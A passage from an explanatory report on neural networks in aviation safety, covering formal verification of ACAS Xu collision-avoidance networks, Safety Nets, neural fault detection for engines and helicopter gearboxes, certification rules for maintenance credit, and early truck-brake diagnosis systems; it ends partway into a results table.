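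Their program, Reluplex, tries to avoid most of the splitting. It looks for an input that would violate the property, using the simplex method, a standard technique for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It temporarily allows mismatches between a ReLU's input and output, then repairs them. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each neuron's possible values, because a ReLU whose input must be positive, or must be negative, has only one case left. After the program had split about 10% of the ReLUs, this narrowing often reduced all the others to one case.

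If the search finds a violating input, that input is a counterexample. If it rules out every case, the property holds throughout the stated region. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| | Property | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
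| 3 | If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | Proved for 42 networks |
| 4 | The same holds if it is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | Proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | If it is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network |
| 6 | If it is sufficiently far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network |
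| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 network |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network |
| 9 | If it is nearby and the last advisory was "weak right", the next is "strong left" | Proved for 1 network |
| 10 | If it is far away after an earlier "strong left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network |

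Altogether, the program produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and did not finish five checks. Property 5, which covers the encounter above, took more than five hours to check, and property 6 took about 50 hours for a single network.

The counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy between a network and the table that had also shown up in simulations. Katz and colleagues expected to correct it by retraining. Retraining changes the weights, so any earlier proof about that network would have to be repeated.

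They judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may not favour "clear of conflict" even if the other aircraft is far away. This may be sensible, but it means that the written property was wrong, not the networks. A proof is only as useful as the property it proves, and people may not discover a mistake in the property until a proof fails.

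The properties are also narrow. Property 3 applies only when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, nearly head-on, and both flying at 960 feet per second or more. These conditions cover about one forty-millionth of the volume of a network's input space. Volume is a crude measure because most states are harmless. Still, the program checked only the first four properties for most of the 45 networks.

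Katz and colleagues also tested how easily small input errors could change an advisory. For one of five chosen states, they found that changing the inputs by at most 0.05 could alter the advisory, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could. They could prove the equivalent property for all states at once only on small networks.

### What newer verification tools can do

Developers compare their verification tools each year in a competition called VNN-COMP, which still uses the ACAS Xu networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered, up from the eight reported the previous year in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The ACAS Xu set has 186 problems because the organisers now apply the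 first four properties to all 45 networks. Tools get 116 seconds for each problem, whereas the original times ranged from seconds to days.

Most leading tools combine two ideas, bound propagation and branch and bound. Bound propagation calculates the range of possible values at each neuron from the range of the inputs. In the network above, x lies between 0 and 3, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges shows only that y is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the property.

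The tool therefore branches, splitting the inputs at x = 2. Below 2, the second ReLU is always zero and the first is at most 1, so y is at most 1. Above 2, both ReLUs are active. If the tool keeps track of the formulas as well as the ranges, it finds that y = (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1. It then needs only two cases instead of four, and a graphics processor can work on thousands of cases at once.

α,β-CROWN, which works in this way, came first overall in the 2026 competition. The ranking adds up scores from many benchmarks, so it does not show how many ACAS Xu properties each tool settled. These problems seem to have become less demanding. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen consider many established benchmarks too easy or too hard to be informative, and they built harder problems from the ACAS Xu ones. The 2026 competition also included two new sets of 50 ACAS Xu problems, in a format that can express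 relations between several networks or several runs of the same network.

The competition's rules allow for errors in the tools themselves, which matters because a mistake in a verifier could produce a false proof. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. One benchmark uses problems whose answers the organisers already know, and another hides counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, was built largely by an AI coding assistant over two months. Anyone relying on its proofs for an aircraft would need evidence about the tool as well as the network.

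Size remains a problem for exact methods. Each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact verification is impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. The limit depends on the network and the property being checked. α,β-CROWN settled about 95% of 60,000 problems on image classifiers within 1,000 seconds each, but those classifiers had been trained to be robust, and each problem concerned only slight changes to a single image.

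Levy and Perl recommend statistical estimates instead. They cite a comparison on ACAS Xu networks in which one such method, RoMA, took less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. RoMA's estimated failure probabilities differed from the exact ones by less than 1%. Such estimates are useful for finding fragile networks, but an error near one percentage point would be far too large for checking a target of one in a billion. RoMA also assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, which Levy and Perl acknowledge is not always true.

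### From one advisory to a whole encounter

In the encounter described earlier, "strong right" was the correct advisory, and Katz and colleagues proved that the network would give it. But the two aircraft were closing at 400 feet per second and would pass each other about 0.7 seconds later, 89 feet apart. A right turn of 3 degrees per second would add less than 3 feet to that distance, so the advisory came far too late to help.

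The important question is whether earlier advisories would have kept the aircraft out of this position. This is a closed-loop problem, because each advisory changes the aircraft's path and also becomes the "previous advisory" that selects the next network. Advisories that are each reasonable on their own could still lead to a collision, for example by alternating between left and right. Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the advisories avoids collisions, and left that to future work.

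Closed-loop reachability is one way to do this. The analyst starts with a set of possible encounters and finds every advisory the networks could give in that set. The analyst then calculates every position the aircraft could reach by the time of the next advisory, and repeats both steps until the encounter is over. If none of the resulting sets includes a collision, no encounter in the original set can end in one.

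This conclusion holds only under the model's assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot responds and how the other aircraft may manoeuvre. The calculation usually overestimates the sets, because their exact shapes become too complicated to store. The excess can build up with each step until the sets include collisions that could never happen, which leaves the analyst with neither a proof nor a real counterexample.

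In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer applied reachability analysis to HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. According to Christensen and colleagues, Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop avoidance properties for both. This is much closer to what an authority would want than a proof about one advisory, but HCAS and VCAS are considerably simpler than ACAS X. Christensen and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison of verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found no tool that could both settle every question and handle large problems.

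### Proofs and rounding errors

Another objection is that most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, while a computer stores each number with limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the final digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before the addition gives 1. Two computers that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders may get slightly different scores. If the two best advisories have almost equal scores, the difference could change the advisory.

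The verifier can also make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic was usually at least ten times slower. The program measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Most runs needed no more than two recalculations. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these precautions increased confidence but did not guarantee correct results. Strictly speaking, the 130 proofs are not yet proofs about the software that would run on an aircraft.

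The competition provides evidence that this matters in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the requirements only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly. They still gave full points if the output missed it by no more than 0.0001, but such a counterexample could no longer discredit another tool's proof. They concede that the result of a very close case may still depend on details of the computer's arithmetic.

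There are several possible replies to the objection. Katz and colleagues suggest repeating the final solution in exact arithmetic, or having the verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say that its calculations remain sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also prove a stronger property than they need, for example that the best advisory beats every other by more than the largest possible rounding error. This stronger property fails where the best two advisories are almost equal, and such states must exist wherever the best advisory changes.

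### Safety Nets

Instead of proving that a network is correct, engineers can find all its mistakes and store the right answers. This is the idea of a Safety Net, which Mathieu Damour and colleagues introduced for ACAS Xu in 2021. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table.
2. They compare the network's advisory with the table's advisory everywhere.
3. They store every disagreement, together with the table's advisory.
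4. In flight, the system consults this store first. If the current state is there, it issues the stored advisory. If not, it uses the network.

The system has to consult the store first because a network's output doesn't reliably show when it is wrong. A better network makes the store smaller, but even a poor network would be safe used this way, because the store would correct all its mistakes.

Damour and colleagues divided the possible states into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check each one. If they could not show that the network was consistent with the table throughout a box, they added that box to the store. The result covered continuous regions, but only for one time value and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

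Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS in 2026. They did not use a proof tool. They ran the networks at every point on the tables' grids and recorded each disagreement. They also trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake because it can hide a failure to generalise. Here the aim was to memorise a finite table, and no other inputs existed on which the network could fail. They report that the networks correctly represented at least 97% of the data:

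| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

An agreement of 97.77% leaves about 800,000 wrong advisories in the vertical system, which would be unacceptable without the store. Both systems would fit into 512 MB of memory and took less than a tenth of a millisecond per advisory on a workstation. Christensen and colleagues consider 4 GiB necessary for a table-based ACAS X, which would make the horizontal system about 860 times smaller and the vertical system about 18 times smaller.

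This comparison is too favourable to the Safety Nets, because the 4 GiB figure is for a much more detailed system. HCAS and VCAS need only one advisory for each grid point. A plain list with one byte per point would take up about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but the plain VCAS list could also shrink to about 17 MiB, because half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories.

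The argument that a network saves memory therefore depends on larger systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 for each part of HCAS. A plain list would need more than a gigabyte per part, and a network might need much less, though they do not claim to have shown this. They describe their results as a demonstration of the method and expect a Safety Net for the real system to be considerably larger.

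The simplifications are substantial. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. HCAS also only covers distances up to 56,000 feet, while the standard requires surveillance of head-on traffic out to about 85,000 feet.

The guarantee also applies only at grid points. Real aircraft are almost always between them, so the system replaces the measured state with the nearest grid point. In HCAS, it would treat an aircraft 6,100 feet away and 4 degrees to the left as if it were 7,000 feet away and directly ahead. A system using the original tables interpolates between the scores of neighbouring points instead, so a Safety Net that matches the table at every grid point could still give a different advisory in flight.

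Running the network at every point partly answers the objection about rounding, because the comparison uses the computer's actual output. The result applies to the aircraft only if its computer produces the same outputs as the one that ran the comparison. Otherwise, engineers must repeat the comparison on the aircraft's hardware.

Christensen and colleagues argue that this exhaustive comparison would meet several of the learning assurance objectives of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The comparison is strong evidence that the system reproduces the table, but not that the table prevents collisions, which depends on how well the original decision process represents pilots, aircraft and sensors.

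### Why the method needs a complete table

A Safety Net requires a correct answer for every input the system can receive. Collision avoidance meets this condition because a computer has already solved the decision process and a few numbers describe each state. Even so, going from three inputs to five helps increase the number of states in each part from about 54,000 to 1.2 billion.

A camera can produce far more inputs. A small greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms. Nobody could run a network on all of them or store the exceptions. There is also no table to compare the network with, because people can label only a tiny sample of the possible images.

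The same difficulty affects formal verification of systems such as TaxiNet, a research network that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. One competition benchmark for an image-based taxiing controller works around it by adding a second network that generates the controller's input image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two values for changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check all combinations of those numbers within a stated range. The proof covers the images that the second network can generate, but a real camera may also record glare, dirt on the lens or a vehicle on the taxiway.

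## How do neural networks detect faults in aircraft, and how often are they right?

Nobody can list every way an engine, sensor or gearbox might fail, so engineers cannot check a fault-detection network against a table of correct answers, as the designers of collision avoidance networks could. In simulations, neural networks have identified engine faults with up to 100% accuracy. Their accuracy in service is much harder to establish, because real faults are rare and engineers often never learn what was wrong with a part they removed.

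### Predicting a healthy reading

One approach is to train a network to predict what a sensor should read on a healthy aircraft. For the temperature of an engine's exhaust gas, it could work like this (the figures are invented):

1. Engineers train the network on healthy flights to predict the temperature from other measurements, such as fuel flow, shaft speeds, altitude and airspeed.
2. They run it on other healthy flights and calculate the residual for each reading, which is the measured temperature y minus the predicted temperature ŷ, or r = y − ŷ. They note the average residual μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the residuals spread.
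3. In service, the system calculates z = (r − μ)/σ and raises an alarm if z exceeds a threshold k. For faults that could push the reading either way, it ignores the sign of z.

If the network predicts 612°C and the sensor reads 640°C, the residual is 28°C. With μ = 0 and σ = 10°C, z is 2.8, which raises an alarm if k is 2.5 but not if k is 3.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Suppose the residuals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and a certain fault adds 30°C to the temperature:

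| Threshold k | Alarm if residual exceeds | False alarms, as a share of healthy readings | Missed detections, as a share of faulty readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10°C | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 15°C | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20°C | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 2.5 | 25°C | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 30°C | 0.1% | 50% |

The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. To reduce both kinds, engineers need better information. Averaging four readings with independent errors halves σ, and an alarm set at 15°C would then have a rate of about 0.1% for each kind of error. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because successive readings share some causes of error, such as a badly calibrated sensor.

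A large residual does not show whether the engine or the sensor is at fault. To tell them apart, engineers can train a separate network to predict each sensor's reading from the other sensors. A broken sensor usually disturbs its own residual most, while an engine fault tends to change several in a consistent pattern. Engineers have to choose the inputs carefully, because a network that also receives the sensor's own recent readings may follow a slowly developing fault and predict the faulty value, which keeps the residual small.

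### Reconstructing the data

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own inputs after squeezing them through a layer with few neurons. Readings from a healthy engine are related to one another, so a few numbers are enough to reconstruct them. A fault often breaks these relationships and makes the reconstruction worse. For n readings, the system calculates the average squared error

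E = [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]/n,

where each x is a reading and each x̂ its reconstruction, and raises an alarm if E exceeds a threshold T. Engineers might set T so that 99% of a separate set of healthy flights fall below it. This gives a false alarm rate of about 1%, provided that later flights resemble those flights.

In a made-up example, two shaft speeds, each scaled from 0 to 1, are almost equal on a healthy engine. The autoencoder keeps only their average and reconstructs both speeds from it. Readings of 0.80 and 0.82 average 0.81, so the reconstruction error E is 0.0001. Readings of 0.80 and 0.60 average 0.70, so E is 0.01, a hundred times as large, although either speed could be normal on its own.

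This is a form of anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal behaviour without needing examples of every fault. But it can miss faults that preserve the usual pattern. If a fault slowed both shafts to 0.60, the reconstruction would be perfect and the system would raise no alarm. A healthy engine can also trigger a false alarm when it operates from a hot, high-altitude airport that was missing from the training data.

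### Classifying labelled faults

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled with the fault, so it can name the faulty part as well as raise an alarm. The network gives each possible label a score s, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ)/[exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …].

If the scores are 1 for "healthy", 3 for "compressor fault" and 0 for "turbine fault", the probabilities are about 11%, 84% and 4%. Engineers can again choose the threshold for an alarm, for example a probability of "healthy" below 50%.

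The probabilities a network assigns to its labels always add up to 100%, so a new kind of fault still receives one of the existing labels. Labelled examples are also scarce. *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012), a report on a five-year study by GE Aviation, published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, points out that component faults are rare. The symptoms of a single type of fault can also vary, so nobody knows how many examples would be needed.

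### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 in every 10,000 flights has a fault, and a system detects 99% of faults but also raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy flights. These numbers are invented. Over a million flights, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty flights | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Healthy flights | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

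Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

A second check with the same error rates would also help. If its errors were independent of the first system's, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so about half the remaining alarms would be real. But two systems that use the same sensor will often make the same mistake.

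Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for rare faults. The system in this example is right on 99% of flights, but a system that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99%.

The same detector would be more useful where faults are more common. Ali's (1990) survey, *Intelligent systems in aerospace*, reports 27 major incidents in ground tests of the Space Shuttle's main engine, compared with more than 1,200 successful firings. With a fault in about 2% of tests, roughly two-thirds of the detector's alarms would be real.

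### Early systems

LEADER, one of the systems in Ali's survey, combined a neural network with other methods to diagnose faults in the Shuttle engine. The network had learned which patterns of sensor readings went with which faults, and it listed possible faults with their estimated likelihoods. A separate program then used knowledge of the engine's design to check whether the events expected with each fault had occurred. Ali reports that the pattern matching was fast and successful if the fault belonged to one of the categories in the training data, but he gives no error rates.

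The aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas patented a different design, which Urnes and Bond (1999), in *Neural network fault diagnostics systems and related method*, describe. It uses one network to predict how a part behaves when healthy and another for each known fault:

1. The system repeatedly compares the part's behaviour with the healthy prediction over a set period. If most of the comparisons agree, it treats the part as healthy.
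2. If they do not, it compares the behaviour with the prediction for each known fault.
3. If one of these matches, the system reports that fault. If none does, it reports an unknown fault, and engineers can later use the data to train another network.

Because this design predicts healthy behaviour separately, it has a way to handle new faults that an ordinary classifier lacks. Urnes and Bond tested it on an electric actuator with two pumps and two motors. When they induced a pump leak, the motor's speed departed from the healthy prediction and closely matched the prediction for a failed pump.

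The patent gives average error rates of 40% to 50% for existing aircraft systems, but no rate for its own. Detecting one induced leak shows that the method can work, but not how often it does. Patent examiners judge whether an invention is new and do not assess its safety. The patent also lists aircraft brakes, cars, ships and household appliances as possible applications, but reports no tests on any of them.

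### Results on simulated engines

*Intelligent Event Detection in Aircraft Engines* (Noel, 2008), a master's thesis funded by GE Aviation, shows how difficult it is to cover a whole flight. It cites a 90% rate of false positive diagnoses for a system then in use, which relied only on data from take-off. As a result, maintenance crews removed many parts unnecessarily. Noel wanted to use data from the rest of the flight as well.

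GE supplied a simulation of a commercial turbofan and models of faults in its main components, and Noel could make the faults small, medium or large. A conventional filter compared the sensor readings with the output of a physics-based model of a healthy engine and condensed the differences into six numbers. The neural network then had to identify the fault from those numbers.

The network identified faults with 100% accuracy at eight combinations of speed and altitude, including take-off, climb, cruise and descent. Noel had trouble extending it to more combinations and switched to a probabilistic neural network, which achieved 92.4% accuracy across 234 of them. That figure does not separate false alarms from missed faults or from faults attributed to the wrong component. Even if only 1% of the simulated healthy cases produced false alarms, most alarms in airline service could be false, because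 faults are rare there.

Many later studies use C-MAPSS, a NASA program that also simulates a turbofan. In its best-known data sets, engines deteriorate until they fail, and researchers try to predict how many flights each engine has left. Accurate predictions may help an airline plan repairs, but their average error does not measure how often healthy engines trigger false alarms. A newer collection, N-CMAPSS, uses flight conditions recorded on real aircraft to make the simulated flights more realistic, but the engines and faults are still simulated.

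### How test scores can mislead

A simulated fault is usually cleaner than a real one. GE's fault models, for instance, scaled the airflow and efficiency of a component. A network trained on simulated data like this may learn the effects of that scaling without learning to recognise a damaged compressor blade. Real data also contain sensor faults and sudden changes after maintenance. In its first trial, the CAA's system highlighted six problems that the existing monitoring had missed, and five of them were faults in the monitoring equipment.

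Leakage between training and test data is another problem. If researchers shuffle all their readings before dividing them, readings from the same engine end up in both sets. The CAA study found that individual gearboxes tend to have their own normal levels, so a network could learn to recognise one faulty gearbox and score well without learning what the fault looks like in others. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all the data from each gearbox in the same set, and by choosing the alarm threshold before they see the test results.

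Some scoring rules also overstate how well a detector performs. Under a common rule called point adjustment, if a detector raises an alarm at any moment during a fault, every reading in that fault counts as detected. Suppose a recording has 1,000 readings, 100 of them during a single fault, and a detector raises alarms at random on 5% of the readings. It will typically flag 5 of the faulty readings and 45 of the healthy ones. The usual summary score, F1, combines the share of faulty readings found with the share of alarms that are real. Here it is 0.07 out of 1 without point adjustment and 0.82 with it.

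Point adjustment counts those 5 hits as 100 and raises the score to 0.82, although the alarms are still random. A random detector has a 99.4% chance of hitting a fault this long at least once.

Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that a mechanic needs only one timely alarm, so requiring one at every reading would be too harsh. But that is a reason to count the fault once instead of 100 times. A more useful test would report the share of faults detected, how early the alarms came, and the number of false alarms per flying hour.

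### Learned monitoring on helicopters

A single broken part in a helicopter's rotor or its gearbox can cause a crash. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2024/009/R* (2024) estimates that some designs have more than a hundred such parts. Since the early 1990s, North Sea operators have used health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS), which record vibration and condense it into "condition indicators", such as the strength of vibration at the frequency at which two gears mesh. Conventional systems compare each indicator with a threshold.

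In 2002 this approach missed a large crack in the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter. Some indicators had been rising, but none was unusual compared with the rest of the fleet. Mechanics removed the gearbox only because a metal fragment that had broken off at the crack by chance triggered a separate warning.

The CAA commissioned a system that examined several indicators together. GE used Gaussian mixtures rather than a neural network, although the CAA described the system as "artificial intelligence", according to FlightGlobal's press report *UK CAA awards R&D contract intended to bring significant improvements*. Gaussian mixtures describe normal data as a combination of several bell-shaped clusters. Readings far from every cluster have a low probability and may trigger an alert. The system has the same purpose as an autoencoder and many of the same problems.

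The training data contained unknown faults, so GE's method removed clusters that did not seem typical of the fleet. Its engineers would normally have treated 1% or 2% of the data as suspect, but chose 8% here because so many sensors had been faulty. When they ran the system on old data from a cracked gearbox, it raised an alert about 40 flying hours before the gearbox was removed. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew about this case, which was one of the reasons for the research.

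Bristow Helicopters then tried the system on its AS332L Super Pumas, a fleet of 15 when the research began:

| | First trial, 2006 | Second trial, 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the existing system, per 100 hours | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| Alerts from the learned system, per 100 hours | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Alerts from the learned system with a stricter threshold, per 100 hours | Not calculated | 5.3 |

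The existing system's figure for 2008 does not account for a new filter that would have hidden some alerts from its users. With the stricter threshold, the learned system would have raised over 60% fewer alerts and still flagged 14 of the 15 cases that GE selected from the second trial and the months before it.

In the first trial, the learned system missed damage to tail rotor bearings that the existing system had detected. GE added models that focused on the relevant shafts, and these flagged the damage when engineers ran them on the earlier data.

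Neither trial can establish how often the alerts were right. GE counted an alert as correct if Bristow decided that maintenance was necessary and the readings returned to normal afterwards. But the readings could also return to normal after a healthy gearbox that vibrated unusually was replaced. Bristow asked the manufacturer to take suspect gearboxes apart and report what it found, but received no reports during either trial. The CAA nevertheless concluded that the system was effective and practical, and AgustaWestland had licensed the system for the AW139 helicopter by the time the CAA published the study.

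Other learned systems for helicopters are not neural networks either. For example, *Fault detection in operating helicopter drivetrain components* (2018) uses a support vector method, which draws a boundary around normal data. One exception is the US Navy's transmission monitor from the 1990s.

### The loss of G-REDL

On 1 April 2009, the Super Puma helicopter G-REDL crashed into the North Sea after its main gearbox broke up. Both pilots and all 14 passengers died (Werfelman, 2012). The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported that a gear had cracked through fatigue (*Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL*, 2011).

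The helicopter had a monitoring system, which was compulsory for offshore flights in the UK (AAIB, 2009). But the vibration data showed no unusual trend in the part of the gearbox that failed, and the AAIB found that the system had only a limited ability to detect damage to that type of gear bearing.

A magnetic detector in the gearbox did collect metal debris. The monitoring system logged 667 warnings from it on 24 March, but nobody investigated because the ground computer displayed no alert. The AAIB found that the computer's summary screens did not show alerts if staff had not closed the data card correctly.

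The next day, 36 flying hours before the accident, engineers found a metal particle on the detector and mistook it for silver or cadmium plating. After a misunderstanding with the manufacturer, they did not carry out an inspection that involved removing the affected part of the gearbox. The detector registered more debris about three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, but the helicopter had no way to alert the crew.

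According to AAIB's *Air Accident Report* (2011), the monitoring system was EuroHUMS, which used condition indicators with set thresholds. The accident is therefore evidence about vibration monitoring in general, not about neural networks. A network would not necessarily have done better, because no analysis of sensor data can reliably detect vibration that barely reaches the sensors from a damaged bearing, and a correct alert is useless if nobody sees it.

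### When monitoring replaces an inspection

The assurance a monitoring system needs depends on what happens if it misses a fault. Suppose an inspection finds 90% of cracks and a monitoring system finds 80%. If they miss cracks independently, using both cuts the share of cracks missed from 10% to 2%. Replacing the inspection with the monitoring system raises it to 20%.

Regulators use the term "maintenance credit" when operators rely on monitoring to change or replace a maintenance task. In Europe, EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) distinguishes three uses of vibration monitoring on large helicopters:

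| Use | What EASA expects |
| --- | --- |
| Supplementary information | Approval of the installation. The system may not replace any maintenance task on which safety depends, and its documents must state that it provides no safety benefit. |
| Meeting an operating rule, for example for offshore flights | Compliance with a specific rule on vibration monitoring, CS 29.1465, although other measures must already protect against the failure. |
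| Credit | Compliance with CS 29.1465, and safety objectives that reflect the consequences of an undetected fault. |

EASA's *CS 29.1465 Vibration Health Monitoring* (2022) calls for "a reliable means of early detection" of the faults the system is meant to monitor. Commenting on EASA's 2024 changes, a supplier of monitoring systems objected to the statement about safety benefit, arguing that extra data can prompt maintenance before a catastrophic failure. That may well be true, but a supplier seeking approval only for supplementary information does not have to prove it.

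An applicant for credit has to identify the damage that the system will monitor and work out what would happen if it went undetected. EASA may relax its safety objectives if independent inspections would provide at least one clear opportunity to find the damage, and may relax them further if there would be two or more. The applicant can also show that the damage rarely begins, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 flight hours for damage that could lead to a catastrophe. Evidence from the same design in service carries more weight than evidence from similar designs. EASA also expects a controlled introduction into service, during which the applicant checks how well the system performs.

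The FAA makes a similar distinction in *AC 43-218*, which it updated in December 2025. A system is "certified for credit" if its approved design adds to, replaces or intervenes in accepted maintenance practices. An operator can then use the system's data as the sole source for deciding whether the equipment it monitors is in a safe condition. AIN's *FAA Issues Guidance for Aircraft Health Programs* (2022) reports that commercial operators also need authorisation to use such a programme.

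For helicopters, the FAA has older guidance called MG 15. Its main elements, listed by Lougee (2002) in *HUMS*, include assessing how critical the whole chain is, from the sensor to the maintenance decision, and validating the monitoring method and its rejection limits. In 2024, EASA stopped recognising MG 15 for certifying vibration monitoring. The UK CAA's guidance for offshore helicopters, *AMC1 SPA.HOFO.155 Vibration health monitoring (VHM) system*, still refers to it for credit.

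Some operators have received limited maintenance credit. *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit*, an article by the consultancy Aerossurance, reports that Sikorsky used monitoring data to extend the lives of individual main rotor hubs. It does not attribute the extensions to a neural network.

SAE International's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* gives applicants a process and a checklist, but leaves the applicant and the regulator to decide how much evidence is enough. For a learned system, they would need to know how many real faults it misses. The Bristow trials could not measure this without reports on the condition of the gearboxes.

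## What is known about neural networks that diagnose truck brakes?

A truck's brakes are easier to check than a helicopter's gearbox because a mechanic can measure their adjustment with a ruler. Researchers could therefore compare a network's diagnosis with the brake's actual condition. Even so, the main published results come from small workshop tests, laboratory rigs and repair records, and many concern the truck's air supply or use machine learning methods other than neural networks.

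### How an air brake works and what goes wrong

Heavy trucks brake with compressed air:

1. A compressor pumps air into reservoirs. A governor switches it on and off to keep the pressure within a set range.
2. When the driver presses the pedal, a valve lets air from the reservoirs into a brake chamber at each wheel.
3. The air moves a rod, called the pushrod, out of the chamber.
4. In a cam brake, the pushrod turns an S-shaped cam, which presses the brake linings against the inside of a rotating drum. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes two alternatives: a wedge that does the same job as the cam, and pads that grip a disc from both sides.

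The distance the pushrod travels is its stroke. As the linings wear, or the drum expands with heat, the gap between them widens and the stroke gets longer. In *Brake Fault Identification and Fault-Tolerant Directional Stability Control of Heavy Road Vehicles*, Raveendran, Devika and Subramanian (2020) explain that braking torque falls sharply once the stroke passes a certain length. According to Safe-D, a US university research programme, leaks and long strokes both delay braking and reduce the torque at the wheels.

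| Fault | Effect | Signals that can reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air leak | Slower, weaker braking | Pressure that falls while the pedal is held down, or a compressor that runs more than usual |
| Excess pushrod stroke | Slower, weaker braking | Pushrod travel, pressure changes in the brake chamber, wheel speeds |
| Worn linings | Longer stroke | Lining thickness, pushrod travel |
| Overheating | Drum expansion and longer stroke, faster wear | Temperature at each wheel |
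| Poor balance between tractor and trailer | One does too much of the work, and the truck may jackknife | The pressure at which each axle starts to brake, differences in temperature |

Most of these signals can also change when the brakes have no fault. A compressor runs more when the driver brakes often, and wheel speeds depend on the load and the grip of the road. This makes it hard to set a single threshold for each signal and is the main reason for trying a learned method.

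### The system Eaton built

*Neural Network Toolbox* lists "truck brake diagnosis systems" among the applications that appeared after the DARPA study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which ended in February 1988. The entry probably refers to a system from Eaton, a US maker of truck parts. *Cooperating Artificial Neural and Knowledge-Based Systems in a Truck Fleet Brake-Balance Application* (Smith, 1990) describes that system. The link is an inference, but the dates fit, since Eaton began work in October 1988 and presented the system at two conferences in 1990.

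Eaton offered free brake-balance checks to large truck fleets. A technician attached a test device to a truck and ran five tests, such as applying the brakes fully or releasing them. Each test produced a graph, usually with a line for each of the five axles and one for the control pressure. A single expert could interpret the graphs well, but field staff could not learn to do it in a reasonable time, and customers could wait one to three months for a report.

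Smith's team, working with the neural network company HNC, trained one network per test to label its graph good or bad. These are the results, along with the score of a program that always answered "good", which follows from the number of graphs of each kind:

| Test | Good graphs | Bad graphs | Always "good" | Eaton's rules of thumb | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
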